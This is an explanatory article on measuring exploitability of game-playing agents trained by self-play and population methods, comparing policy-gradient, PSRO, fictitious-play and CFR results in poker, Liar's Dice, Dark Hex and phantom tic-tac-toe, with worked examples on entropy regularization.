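# How exploitable game-playing agents remain after large-scale self-play and population training

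## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to be exploitable?

Exploitability measures how much a player would lose, on average, to an opponent who plays the best possible counter to its strategy. The concept comes from game theory, and researchers use it to judge how far a game-playing program is from perfect play. A player with zero exploitability does not lose, on average, to any opponent.

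Many of the strongest game programs learned at least partly by self-play, which means training against current or past copies of themselves. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces the practice from Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program through TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. Programs of this kind have since beaten top professionals at Go and poker. But a program with a winning record can still lose to an unusual strategy that nobody has tried yet. Exploitability is how badly a program would do against the opponent best able to beat it, which makes it a stricter standard than a winning record and much harder to measure.

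### Strategies, hidden information and best responses

The definition works best for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, such as chess, Go, rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker. A strategy, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player may face. A deterministic strategy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a mixed strategy randomizes.

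Chess players see the whole board, but a poker player has to act without knowing whether the opponent holds aces or nothing. Game theorists group all the situations a player cannot tell apart into one information set, and a strategy assigns a single set of action probabilities to the whole group. Simultaneous moves can be described the same way. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced a software library of games and learning algorithms, rewrites rock-paper-scissors as a turn-based game in which one player writes down a move and lays it face down, and then the other does the same. The second player is in one of three situations, depending on what the first player wrote, and all three belong to the same information set.

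When one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary problem of maximizing a score, and the strategy that scores highest is the best response. In a small game, a computer can find it by working backwards from the final positions and choosing the action with the highest expected score at each information set. Where information is hidden, it must first weight each situation in the set by how often the fixed strategy leads there. The best responder therefore knows how often the opponent bluffs, but not whether a particular bet is a bluff. At least one best response is always deterministic, so there is no need to check strategies that randomize.

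If two strategies are best responses to each other, neither player gains by changing alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium carries a guarantee, thanks to a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write $u_1$ for the average payoff to player 1 and $\pi_1, \pi_2$ for the two strategies. Then

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

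The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee against the worst opponent, and the right side is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. The two sides are equal, and this number is called the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors has value zero, but other games favour one seat. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) computes a value of about 0.667 for the first player in phantom tic-tac-toe, where the players do not see each other's marks. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value for their seat against any opponent, so a player who follows one and takes each seat half the time cannot lose on average.

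That guarantee disappears with more than two players, or when interests are only partly opposed. Schmid's example is the game of Chicken at a crossroads, where it is an equilibrium for either driver to go while the other stops. If each driver picks "go" from a different equilibrium, they crash.

### The formulas, and a factor of two

For a pair of strategies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, add up what a best response wins against each of them:

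$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2')$$

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{NashConv}(\pi)$$

Exploitability is the average, over the two seats, of what a best response gains beyond the game's value. The value cancels out of the formula because it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, this helps in practice, since finding the value is generally as hard as solving the game.

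Some authors measure each player's gain from the current score instead of from the game's value, but the total is the same. Suppose one player always plays rock and the other always plays paper. Relative to the current score, the rock player gains 2 by switching to scissors and the paper player gains nothing. Relative to the game's value of zero, a best response wins 1 against each player. Either way, NashConv is 2 and exploitability is 1.

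The halving causes more trouble because papers apply it inconsistently. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) defines exploitability in two-player zero-sum games as the undivided sum, so its figure is twice what Rudolph and colleagues would report for the same strategies. *StratFormer* (2026) takes NashConv from the OpenSpiel library and halves it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce published results, had to convert between the two conventions. It also had to convert units, because poker researchers often count in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A reader who compares papers without checking their definitions could mistake a difference in convention for a twofold improvement.

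For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, and a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

| Opponent | Opponent's average winnings per game |
|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
| Always paper | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Always scissors | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| One third each | 0 |

The best response is to always play paper, which wins an average of 0.1 per game. If both players use this flawed strategy, NashConv is 0.2 and exploitability is 0.1. If one of them plays uniformly at random instead, the flaw counts only once and exploitability falls to 0.05.

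The last row of the table matters most for testing. The uniform player uses the equilibrium strategy, and it breaks even on average against the flawed player, however many games they play. It would also break even against a player who always chose rock, the most exploitable kind of player. An equilibrium strategy prevents losses on average but does not target the opponent's mistakes, so drawing a match against a perfect opponent is weak evidence that a player is perfect.

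### Why players must randomize, and why self-play can cycle

Any deterministic strategy in rock-paper-scissors loses every game to its best response, while choosing each move with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. In games of perfect information, players never need to randomize, because reasoning backwards from the end always finds an optimal deterministic strategy. When information is hidden, predictable play can reveal it. For example, if a poker player bets only with strong cards, the opponent knows when to fold. Schmid et al. found a link between the number of situations the opponent might be in and the number of actions an optimal strategy has to randomize over.

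This is the trouble with naive self-play, in which each side keeps improving against the other's latest strategy. If the process settles down, the result is an equilibrium, because each strategy is then a best response to the other. It need not settle down. Schmid gives a game with these payoffs to the player who picks the row:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | −2 |
| Row B | −2 | 4 |

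At equilibrium, both players choose A two thirds of the time, and the value is zero. If they instead take turns switching to a best response, they cycle through strategies that are all exploitable. When the column player is on B, the row player moves to B, the column player switches to A, the row player follows to A, and the column player returns to B.

Averaging over the cycle does not help either. Each player has spent half the time on each action. A half-and-half row player loses 0.5 a game to constant A, and a half-and-half column player loses 1 a game to constant B, which gives an exploitability of 0.75. Rock-paper-scissors is misleading here because its cycle passes through the three moves equally often, so the average happens to be the equilibrium.

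Updating a policy in smaller steps does not by itself prevent cycling. Rudolph and colleagues report that plain policy gradient methods (reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly towards higher expected reward) generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in imperfect-information games. Cycling can also occur in games with perfect information. Schmid constructs one where it happens because each best response plays badly in parts of the game that the current opponent never enters, and the next opponent then goes there.

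### Training methods that aim at an equilibrium

In fictitious play, each new strategy is a best response to the average of all the opponent's earlier strategies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, though convergence can be very slow. To play the average, a player draws one past strategy at the start of a game and keeps it to the end. Averaging the action probabilities separately in each situation gives a different and wrong result. In large games, neural versions such as neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) replace the exact best response with one learned by reinforcement learning, and train a second network to imitate the average.

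Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a population of strategies. It computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies, trains a best response to that equilibrium mixture, adds the response to the population and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is pure paper, so PSRO then adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three plays each a third of the time, and no strategy beats it. Exploitability stays at 1 until scissors is added, then drops to 0. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO and showed that several older methods use the same loop with a different mixture of opponents. Self-play trains against the latest copy, and fictitious play trains against all earlier strategies equally. With exact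 best responses and an equilibrium mixture, the loop is the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium but may have to add every strategy in the game first.

League training is a related but looser method. It trains main agents together with exploiters, which are agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses, so that the main agents can fix those weaknesses during training. DeepMind used a league for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) note in *Pipeline PSRO* that neither AlphaStar's training nor that of OpenAI Five, the self-play program for Dota 2, is guaranteed to reach even an approximate equilibrium.

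Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) updates strategies using regret instead of best responses. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned in total by always taking that action. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its positive regret, so with regrets of 3 for paper, 1 for scissors and −2 for rock, the next strategy plays paper three quarters of the time and scissors one quarter. CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, runs a rule of this kind separately at every information set, and the regret of the whole strategy stays small if each local regret does. When two such learners play each other, neither can improve on the pair of average strategies by more than the sum of their average regrets, which shrinks towards zero at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. This guarantee doesn't stop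 the current strategies from cycling.

Regularized policy gradients keep ordinary self-play and damp the cycling. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, the new policy at each information set is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A) \;-\; \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The $\alpha$ term pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" $\rho$, for instance the uniform policy, and the $\eta$ term limits how far the policy moves in one update. PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, has rough counterparts to both terms in its bonus for randomness and its mechanism for controlling the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues base their case for PPO on this similarity.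 One attraction is that the final network can be used directly, without reconstructing an average policy.

### Finding an exploit and ruling one out

If an exploiter wins 0.05 a game from a fixed agent, a best response wins at least 0.05, so apart from sampling error in the match results, the exploiter's score is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. The true value may be much higher. Against the rock-heavy player above, a search that tried only rock and scissors would have found no strategy that wins on average, because it never tried paper.

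An upper bound on exploitability must hold against every possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, checking rock, paper and scissors is enough, because some best response is deterministic. Two-player limit hold'em, a poker variant with fixed bet sizes, has around 10¹⁴ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues call the exact calculation barely feasible. They put two-player no-limit hold'em at around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, too many to traverse in full. For such games, a better search for exploits can improve the lower bound, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers the unexplored parts of the game.

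An agent may still be exploitable when a search for exploits fails. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by self-play. In chess, the exploiter beat a version from early in training but not versions with at least twice as much training. The researchers did not conclude that the later versions were unexploitable, because they suspected that their exploiter, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

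In chess and Go, exploitability itself can fail to separate strong agents from weak ones. A deterministic agent always gives the same reply to the same moves, so anyone who finds one winning line can repeat it forever. Suppose a win counts 1, a loss −1, and draws are impossible, as in Go under the usual half-point compensation for White. With perfect play, one colour always wins. If the agent never loses with that colour, its exploitability is 0. If it has even one losing line with that colour, a best response wins every game from both sides and exploitability is 1, the maximum. No other values are possible, so a Go program that loses with that colour to one bizarre sequence in a billion gets the same score as one that resigns on the first move. Schmid makes the same complaint about chess. Randomness in the agent's move choice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

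Exploitability is a more useful measure in poker than in games that are only won or lost, because poker losses vary in size. A strategy that can be made to lose a hundredth of a big blind per hand is better than one that can be made to lose a whole big blind.

For deterministic agents, Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how hard the exploit is to find, for instance by how much training an exploiter needs. Their Go experiment gives this measure some support. The exploiter learned to beat the agent at every setting they tried, but it took significantly longer when the agent examined more lines of play before each move. The exploit relied on how computer Go scores the end of the game, and human players would have awarded the agent the win, so the experiment is better evidence about the usefulness of the measure than about the agent's grasp of Go. The training one exploiter needed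 is also only an upper bound on the difficulty of beating the agent, since a better exploiter might need less.

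## How exploitable are trained agents in games small enough to check exactly?

For years, researchers tested new training methods on a toy version of poker called Leduc. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card and the players bet. The dealer then turns over a shared card and they bet again. At showdown, a pair with the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card does. The game has 936 information sets, so a computer can find an exact best response in seconds. Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers on learning in games of this kind, and 21 of them used Leduc.

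Even in Leduc, learned agents usually don't reach zero exploitability. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, a library of fast game simulators, trained several methods on 10 million samples each. A player who picks actions uniformly at random has an exploitability of 2.37 chips per hand in Leduc and 0.46 in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards and a single bet. PPO and PQN, a method that learns the value of each action, both did clearly better than random play in Kuhn poker, but their exploitability tended to fluctuate. Using either one as the best-response learner in neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) gave better results in both games, but still didn't reach the optimum in Leduc. Deep CFR, which replaces the tables of CFR with neural networks, came close to solving Kuhn poker in 100 iterations but did poorly in Leduc.

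Variants of PSRO have looked much better on this kind of test. Ordinary PSRO can need a very large population because every best response it adds is deterministic. In each round, *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a best response to the current mixture, as PSRO does, and at the same time trains a new strategy against that best response. It then adds both the best response and the new strategy's average over the round to the population. Because this average randomizes, it can replace many deterministic strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a single strategy that plays each move about a third of the time would bring exploitability near zero.

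The improvement in Leduc was large from the first round. McAleer and colleagues also report much lower exploitability than PSRO and an earlier improvement on it, Anytime PSRO, in Liar's Dice and a tiny version of Battleship. All three games are small. Their Battleship has 1,573 states, their Leduc has 9,457 states, and their Liar's Dice, with one six-sided die per player, has 24,576 information sets.

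### Why results in Leduc transfer poorly

Ten million training steps, spread evenly, would visit each information set in Leduc more than 10,000 times. In a game with 27 million information sets, the same number of steps would reach only about a third of them, once each. Real training spreads its visits unevenly, so some parts of a large game get even less coverage.

Rudolph and colleagues argue that small and large games call for different skills. To do well in Leduc, an agent must learn precise probabilities for a small number of situations that it meets repeatedly. In a large game, it must play well in a vast number of situations it has never met, and it can be strong without closely matching the equilibrium probabilities. So driving exploitability towards zero in Leduc shows that a method can refine a small table of numbers, but very little about how it generalizes.

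The usual alternative to measuring exploitability was to play agents against each other in larger games. The results are hard to compare because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, and because papers used different opponents. BluffJAX still measures exploitability only in Kuhn and Leduc, and evaluates agents in its other eight games by chips won or win rate.

### Five larger games

Rudolph and colleagues wrote a tool that computes exact exploitability in five games, which have from 6 million to 27 million information sets. In their survey of earlier work, the largest game with exact results was the one-die Liar's Dice that McAleer and colleagues used. The smallest of the five games is more than 200 times larger.

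In their version of Liar's Dice, each of the two players secretly rolls two five-sided dice. They take turns making rising claims about how many of the four dice show a given face. Instead of raising, a player may call "liar", which reveals all the dice. The last bidder wins if the claim is true and loses otherwise.

The other four games are versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, which are tic-tac-toe and Hex played without seeing the opponent's moves. Dark Hex uses a three-by-three board of hexagons, where one player tries to connect top to bottom and the other left to right. Under the classical rules, a player who tries an occupied cell learns that it is occupied and picks another, while under the "abrupt" rules the player loses the turn.

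| Game | States | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

A win scores 1 and a loss −1 in all five games, so exploitability runs from 0 to 1. Abrupt Dark Hex has no draws, so an exploitability of 0.20 means that a best responder who alternates seats wins 60% of the games, where an equal player would win 50%.

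Classical Dark Hex is unusual because the first player can force a win without randomizing. Rudolph and colleagues publish the winning strategy and confirm it by playing it against an opponent who moves uniformly at random. It scored exactly 1. Such an opponent plays every possible line with some probability, so a strategy that never loses to it cannot lose to any opponent.

This has a consequence for the measurement. No second player can be blamed for losing a lost game, so all the exploitability comes from the first seat. If a best responder beats the trained first player with probability $p$, then

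$$\text{exploitability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (2p-1)\big) = p$$

The 1 is what a best response earns from the first seat against any opponent, and $2p-1$ is what it earns from the second.

### How to compute the best response in about a minute

The direct way to compute exploitability is to traverse the whole game tree. OpenSpiel does this, and it ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 GB. It took 527 seconds on a smaller version of Liar's Dice with four-sided dice.

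The new tool uses a more compact description, called the sequence form, which dates from the 1960s. It turns a player's strategy into a list of numbers, one for each sequence of actions the player could take, given what the player has seen. Each number is the product of the player's own probabilities of taking those actions, leaving out the opponent's probabilities and those of the deal. Suppose a poker player holding a jack checks with probability 0.8 and, if the opponent then bets, calls with probability 0.5. The entry for "jack, check, call" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

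Write $x$ for player 1's list and $y$ for player 2's. A matrix $A$ holds the payoff for each pair of sequences that ends a game, weighted by the probability of the dice or cards involved. The average payoff to player 1 is then

$$u_1 = x^\top A\, y$$

This expression is linear in each player's list, and that is why the best response becomes cheap. The calculation has three steps.

1. Convert both strategies into $x$ and $y$. This means asking the trained network for its action probabilities at every information set.
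2. Compute $g_1 = Ay$ and $g_2 = -A^\top x$. Each entry of $g_1$ is the payoff that player 1 would collect by completing a given sequence against this particular opponent.
3. Work backwards through each player's information sets, starting from the last decisions. At each one, take the action with the highest total and add that total to the sequence that led there. The number left at the start is the best response's score.

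The exploitability is half the sum of the two scores. The third step takes time proportional to the number of information sets, which is in the millions, so the second step takes up nearly all the computation. In that step, the tool generates the entries of $A$ as it needs them instead of storing it. For the board games, it splits the computation among processor threads by the first two moves, which gives 81 openings. For Liar's Dice, it uses a shortcut that works because all bids are public.

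Computing a best response on a 24-core processor takes 11 seconds in Liar's Dice, 27 seconds in either version of phantom tic-tac-toe and 47 seconds in either version of Dark Hex. Four-sided Liar's Dice takes 0.45 seconds, compared with 527 seconds in OpenSpiel. A full exploitability calculation on the board games takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine, fast enough to measure thousands of agents.

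### Seven algorithms and 7,000 training runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. NFSP represents fictitious play, the original PSRO represents the double oracle family, and ESCHER represents the CFR family. ESCHER, a 2023 method, estimates regrets with neural networks and avoids a reweighting step that made earlier versions of CFR noisy. PPO, MMD and PPG are generic policy gradient methods; PPG is a relative of PPO that trains its value estimates in a separate phase. The seventh, R-NaD, is a more specialized policy gradient method that DeepMind used for its Stratego program.

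The researchers expected the policy gradient methods to perform best, and they acknowledge that this makes their tuning of the other algorithms suspect. They therefore gave every algorithm the same budget and network size, took most of the code and default settings from outside sources, and published every run.

To tune each algorithm, the researchers tried 50 random configurations in each game, drawing most settings from between one eighth and eight times the default. They trained each configuration three times for 10 million steps, using a different random seed each time, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then retrained the five best configurations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. They did this because the best of 50 configurations scores well partly by luck, and retraining with new seeds removes that advantage. The whole study used more than 345,000 processor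 hours.

The three generic policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

PSRO did badly in three of the board games. In Dark Hex, several of its configurations reached an exact equilibrium with some seeds and missed it with others. This fits the game, because the first player needs only a single deterministic strategy, and each of PSRO's best responses is one. The published percentiles for PSRO cover all 50 tuning configurations, good and bad.

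| Game | PSRO, 10th percentile | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Half of the configurations produced agents that a best responder beats essentially every time. The researchers also tried training each best response for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000, in case PSRO's responses were too weak. The 10th percentile of exploitability got worse in all four games, rising to between 0.88 and 0.97. A plausible reason is that longer training per response leaves room for fewer responses in the same 10 million steps.

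The direct matches gave similar results. This table shows MMD's average score per game against five of the other algorithms, with each side moving first half the time.

| Game | PPO | PPG | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
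| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

MMD and PPO draw level in these games, and yet both remain exploitable.

Results depended heavily on the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards the agent for staying random. Averaged over the five games, policy gradient methods did best with values between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults for PPO in seven popular reinforcement learning libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier papers reported PPO as a weak baseline partly because researchers may have run it with far too little randomness for games with hidden information. This might also explain the swings that Reddi and colleagues saw with PPO in Leduc, though nobody has tested that.

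### The gap between learned agents and exact solvers

Even the best of seven learning algorithms may not be close to perfect. Rudolph and colleagues chart the exact exploitability of the policy gradient methods, but they give numbers for MMD's approximate exploitability, from a run that checked their code against earlier results. After 10 million steps, it was about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 in the original MMD paper. Since approximate exploitability is the score of an imperfect exploiter, the true values could be higher.

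The same paper reports results for tabular solvers, which store a separate strategy for every information set instead of using a neural network. They update all of these strategies on each pass through the game. The figures below are for 512 passes.

| Game | CFR | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
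| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.0296 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.193 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0108 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 | 0.102 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0162 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.287 |

Discounted CFR gives less weight to regrets from early passes, when both players were still playing badly. Predictive CFR+ keeps every regret at or above zero and predicts the next update.

MMD's 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe is about 340 times the 0.0004 that discounted CFR reached, and its 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex is about 200 times that solver's 0.001. In the Hex game, a best responder wins at least 60% of games against the MMD agent and about 50.05% against the solver's strategy. (The appendix that describes the tool leaves out the division by two in its formula. If the solver figures are on that doubled scale, the gap is twice as wide.)

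The comparison between algorithms isn't fair, because a solver pass covers the whole game and 10 million steps of play cover a small part of it. In these games, though, the solver doesn't obviously need more computing time. If a pass takes about as long as one best-response calculation, 512 passes over the board games take between four and seven hours on one machine, and the learning algorithms train in minutes or hours. The solver can't scale to games where no computer can hold a table of the strategy, which is why researchers use neural networks. The five benchmark games are useful because both approaches work there, so the solver's results show how far the networks fall short.

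Even with exact best responses and no approximation, fictitious play (the last column of the table) still had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 after 512 passes in every game except classical Dark Hex. NFSP therefore builds on a method that is itself slow to converge. MMD's 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex is close to the 0.19 of exact fictitious play, so the policy gradient result looks better beside fictitious play than beside discounted CFR.

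### How far the ranking can be trusted

Rudolph and colleagues write that their experiments unambiguously support the view that tuned policy gradient methods match or beat more elaborate ones, but they have good reasons for not claiming to have established it.

Four of the five games are small board games with hidden moves, and the ranking varied even across these five. Unlike all five, poker has payoffs that vary in size.

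They also tested only one version of each rival, including the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. This matters most for PSRO, which had trouble in the abrupt games and in phantom tic-tac-toe, apparently because its population of deterministic strategies was too small to support a good mixture. McAleer and colleagues designed Self-Play PSRO to fix that weakness, so it might do much better in these games. But its published results come from games at least 200 times smaller, where ordinary PSRO also produced respectable results, so they don't show whether it would.

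The tuning may also have missed good settings. Each search covered a limited range around the default values, and some defaults came from more relevant sources than others. For the entropy coefficient, the policy gradient methods started from a value that had worked well in earlier research on MMD, which included tests on phantom tic-tac-toe and Abrupt Dark Hex. NFSP started from values that OpenSpiel supplies for Leduc. This could have favored the policy gradient methods, but it cannot fully explain the results, because ESCHER's defaults came mostly from phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger Dark Hex, and ESCHER did worse than NFSP in nearly every match.

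The main caveat for residual exploitability is that all runs stopped at 10 million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point. The figures of 0.14 and 0.20 therefore do not show how low exploitability could go. Longer training would lower them by an unknown amount. How much exploitability would remain depends partly on problems that more steps may not fix, such as bias from the entropy bonus and situations that self-play rarely visits.

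### A better policy gradient method in 2026

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved on these results in three of the five games: Liar's Dice, Abrupt Dark Hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. They started from a source of noise in PPO that persists because of hidden information.

PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average play in that situation. The standard estimator adds up the changes in the position's estimated value from one move to the next after the action. In a game with perfect information, these later changes shrink as both players settle on their best moves, but at an equilibrium with hidden information they persist because the players keep randomizing.

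For example, in matching pennies, player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, then player 2 picks, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium player 2 picks each side half the time, so player 1's choice of heads has an advantage of exactly 0. The standard advantage estimator returns +1 or −1 each time, depending on what player 2 picked. These estimates average to 0, but each one is off by 1, even if the agent's value estimates are perfect.

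Fan and Farina's fix is to train a network that estimates the value of each action, $Q(s,a)$, and not only the value of each position, $V(s)$. The network may look at both players' hidden information during training. With $r$ for the immediate reward, the two versions of a later surprise are

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta^{+} = r + V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

The second estimate compares the outcome with the value of that particular action, so an opponent's random choice no longer adds noise. In matching pennies the estimate becomes exactly 0. In a real game the action values are imperfect, and their errors replace the noise that the method removes. Fan and Farina prove that the method is a net improvement once the action values are accurate enough. They call the algorithm VRPO.

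VRPO's exact exploitability, averaged over five seeds, was more than 15% lower in each of the three games than that of four other policy gradient methods (two forms of PPO, plus MMD and PPG). VRPO used about 5% more compute. The comparison includes no method from the PSRO, fictitious play or CFR families. Fan and Farina describe the baselines as tuned, but they took the method-specific settings from the defaults of a popular code library, so a wider search might shrink the margin. A 15% cut would also leave a large gap to a solver, lowering an exploitability of 0.20 to 0.17, compared with 0.001 for discounted CFR.

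Fan and Farina's baselines did better than the same kinds of method had done for Rudolph and colleagues. Fan and Farina trained for 2,000 rounds of 2,048 games, or about 4 million games. A game of abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so they trained on at least 20 million moves, twice the earlier budget. The extra training may account for part of the improvement, which would fit the observation that exploitability was still falling at 10 million steps. The comparison is less secure for Liar's Dice, because Fan and Farina count 52.4 million information sets and Rudolph and colleagues count 15.7 million.

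Fan and Farina also trained VRPO on two games far too large for the exact calculation. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game for three players, it beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program they tested. In two-player no-limit hold'em, it beat Slumbot, an established poker program, by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, with a margin of error of 19 thousandths. These scores against particular opponents don't measure VRPO's exploitability, which remains unknown in both games.

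## Why does training stop short of zero exploitability?

Longer training would probably close part of the gap between neural networks and exact solvers, but perhaps not all of it. Some methods converge to a point slightly off the equilibrium, however long they run. Others are designed to reach the equilibrium itself, but they can pass through worse strategies on the way, need an impractical number of steps, or never encounter the situations where they play badly.

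### An entropy bonus moves the target

The entropy bonus that damps cycling in policy gradient methods also changes the payoffs, so the agents solve a slightly different game. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that the altered game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive weight on the bonus, and that the weight limits how far this equilibrium can be from the original game's equilibrium. Game theorists call it a quantal response equilibrium. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) traces the idea to a 1995 model by McKelvey and Palfrey in which random noise disturbs the payoffs.

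The size of the shift is easy to work out in a game with these payoffs to the player who picks the row:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 2 | −1 |
| Row B | −1 | 1 |

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row player and the column player choose A. The row player earns $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$ from A and $1-2q$ from B. These are equal at $q=0.4$, and the same calculation for the column player gives $p=0.4$. The value of the game is 0.2.

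With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, a player no longer puts everything on the better action. The log odds of choosing A equal A's advantage over B, divided by the weight:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{5q-2}{\alpha},\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{2-5p}{\alpha}$$

The true equilibrium, $p=q=0.4$, doesn't solve these equations, because both right-hand sides are zero there, which would imply 50–50 play. Solving them numerically gives the following.

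| Weight $\alpha$ | $p$ | $q$ | Least the row player can earn, $1-2p$ | Most the column player can lose, $1-2q$ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.023 | 0.218 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.183 | 0.215 | 0.016 |

The row player chooses A too often, so a column player who always picks B holds the row player to $1-2p$. The column player chooses A too rarely, so a row player who always picks B earns $1-2q$. Exploitability is half the difference between these payoffs. Cutting the weight tenfold reduces exploitability about sixfold, and at still smaller weights exploitability shrinks almost in proportion to the weight.

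The smaller weight is in the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues' policy gradient methods. The toy game doesn't show how much of their agents' exploitability comes from the bonus, because in a longer game the bonus distorts every decision, and the errors could add up or cancel.

### Lowering the weight or moving the reference

The obvious remedy is to anneal the weight, lowering it as training goes on. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) tested this in small games with magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Exploitability levelled off above zero with a constant weight but went to zero with an annealed one.

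But the entropy bonus damps the cycling, and a smaller bonus damps it less. MMD's convergence proof requires the bonus's weight to exceed a constant times the step size, so reducing the weight tenfold also reduces the largest allowed step size tenfold. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compared solvers on matrix games and found that MMD with a small fixed weight kept cycling instead of converging. Annealing therefore has to slow down as it nears the target.

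The alternative is to keep the weight and move the reference. The reference (the "magnet" in MMD) need not be the uniform policy. One can solve the regularized game, make the solution the new magnet, and solve again. In the example, each round adds the log odds of the old solution to the right-hand side of the equations. With the weight fixed at 1, the rounds go like this:

| Round | $p$ | $q$ | Exploitability |
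|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform magnet) | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.049 |
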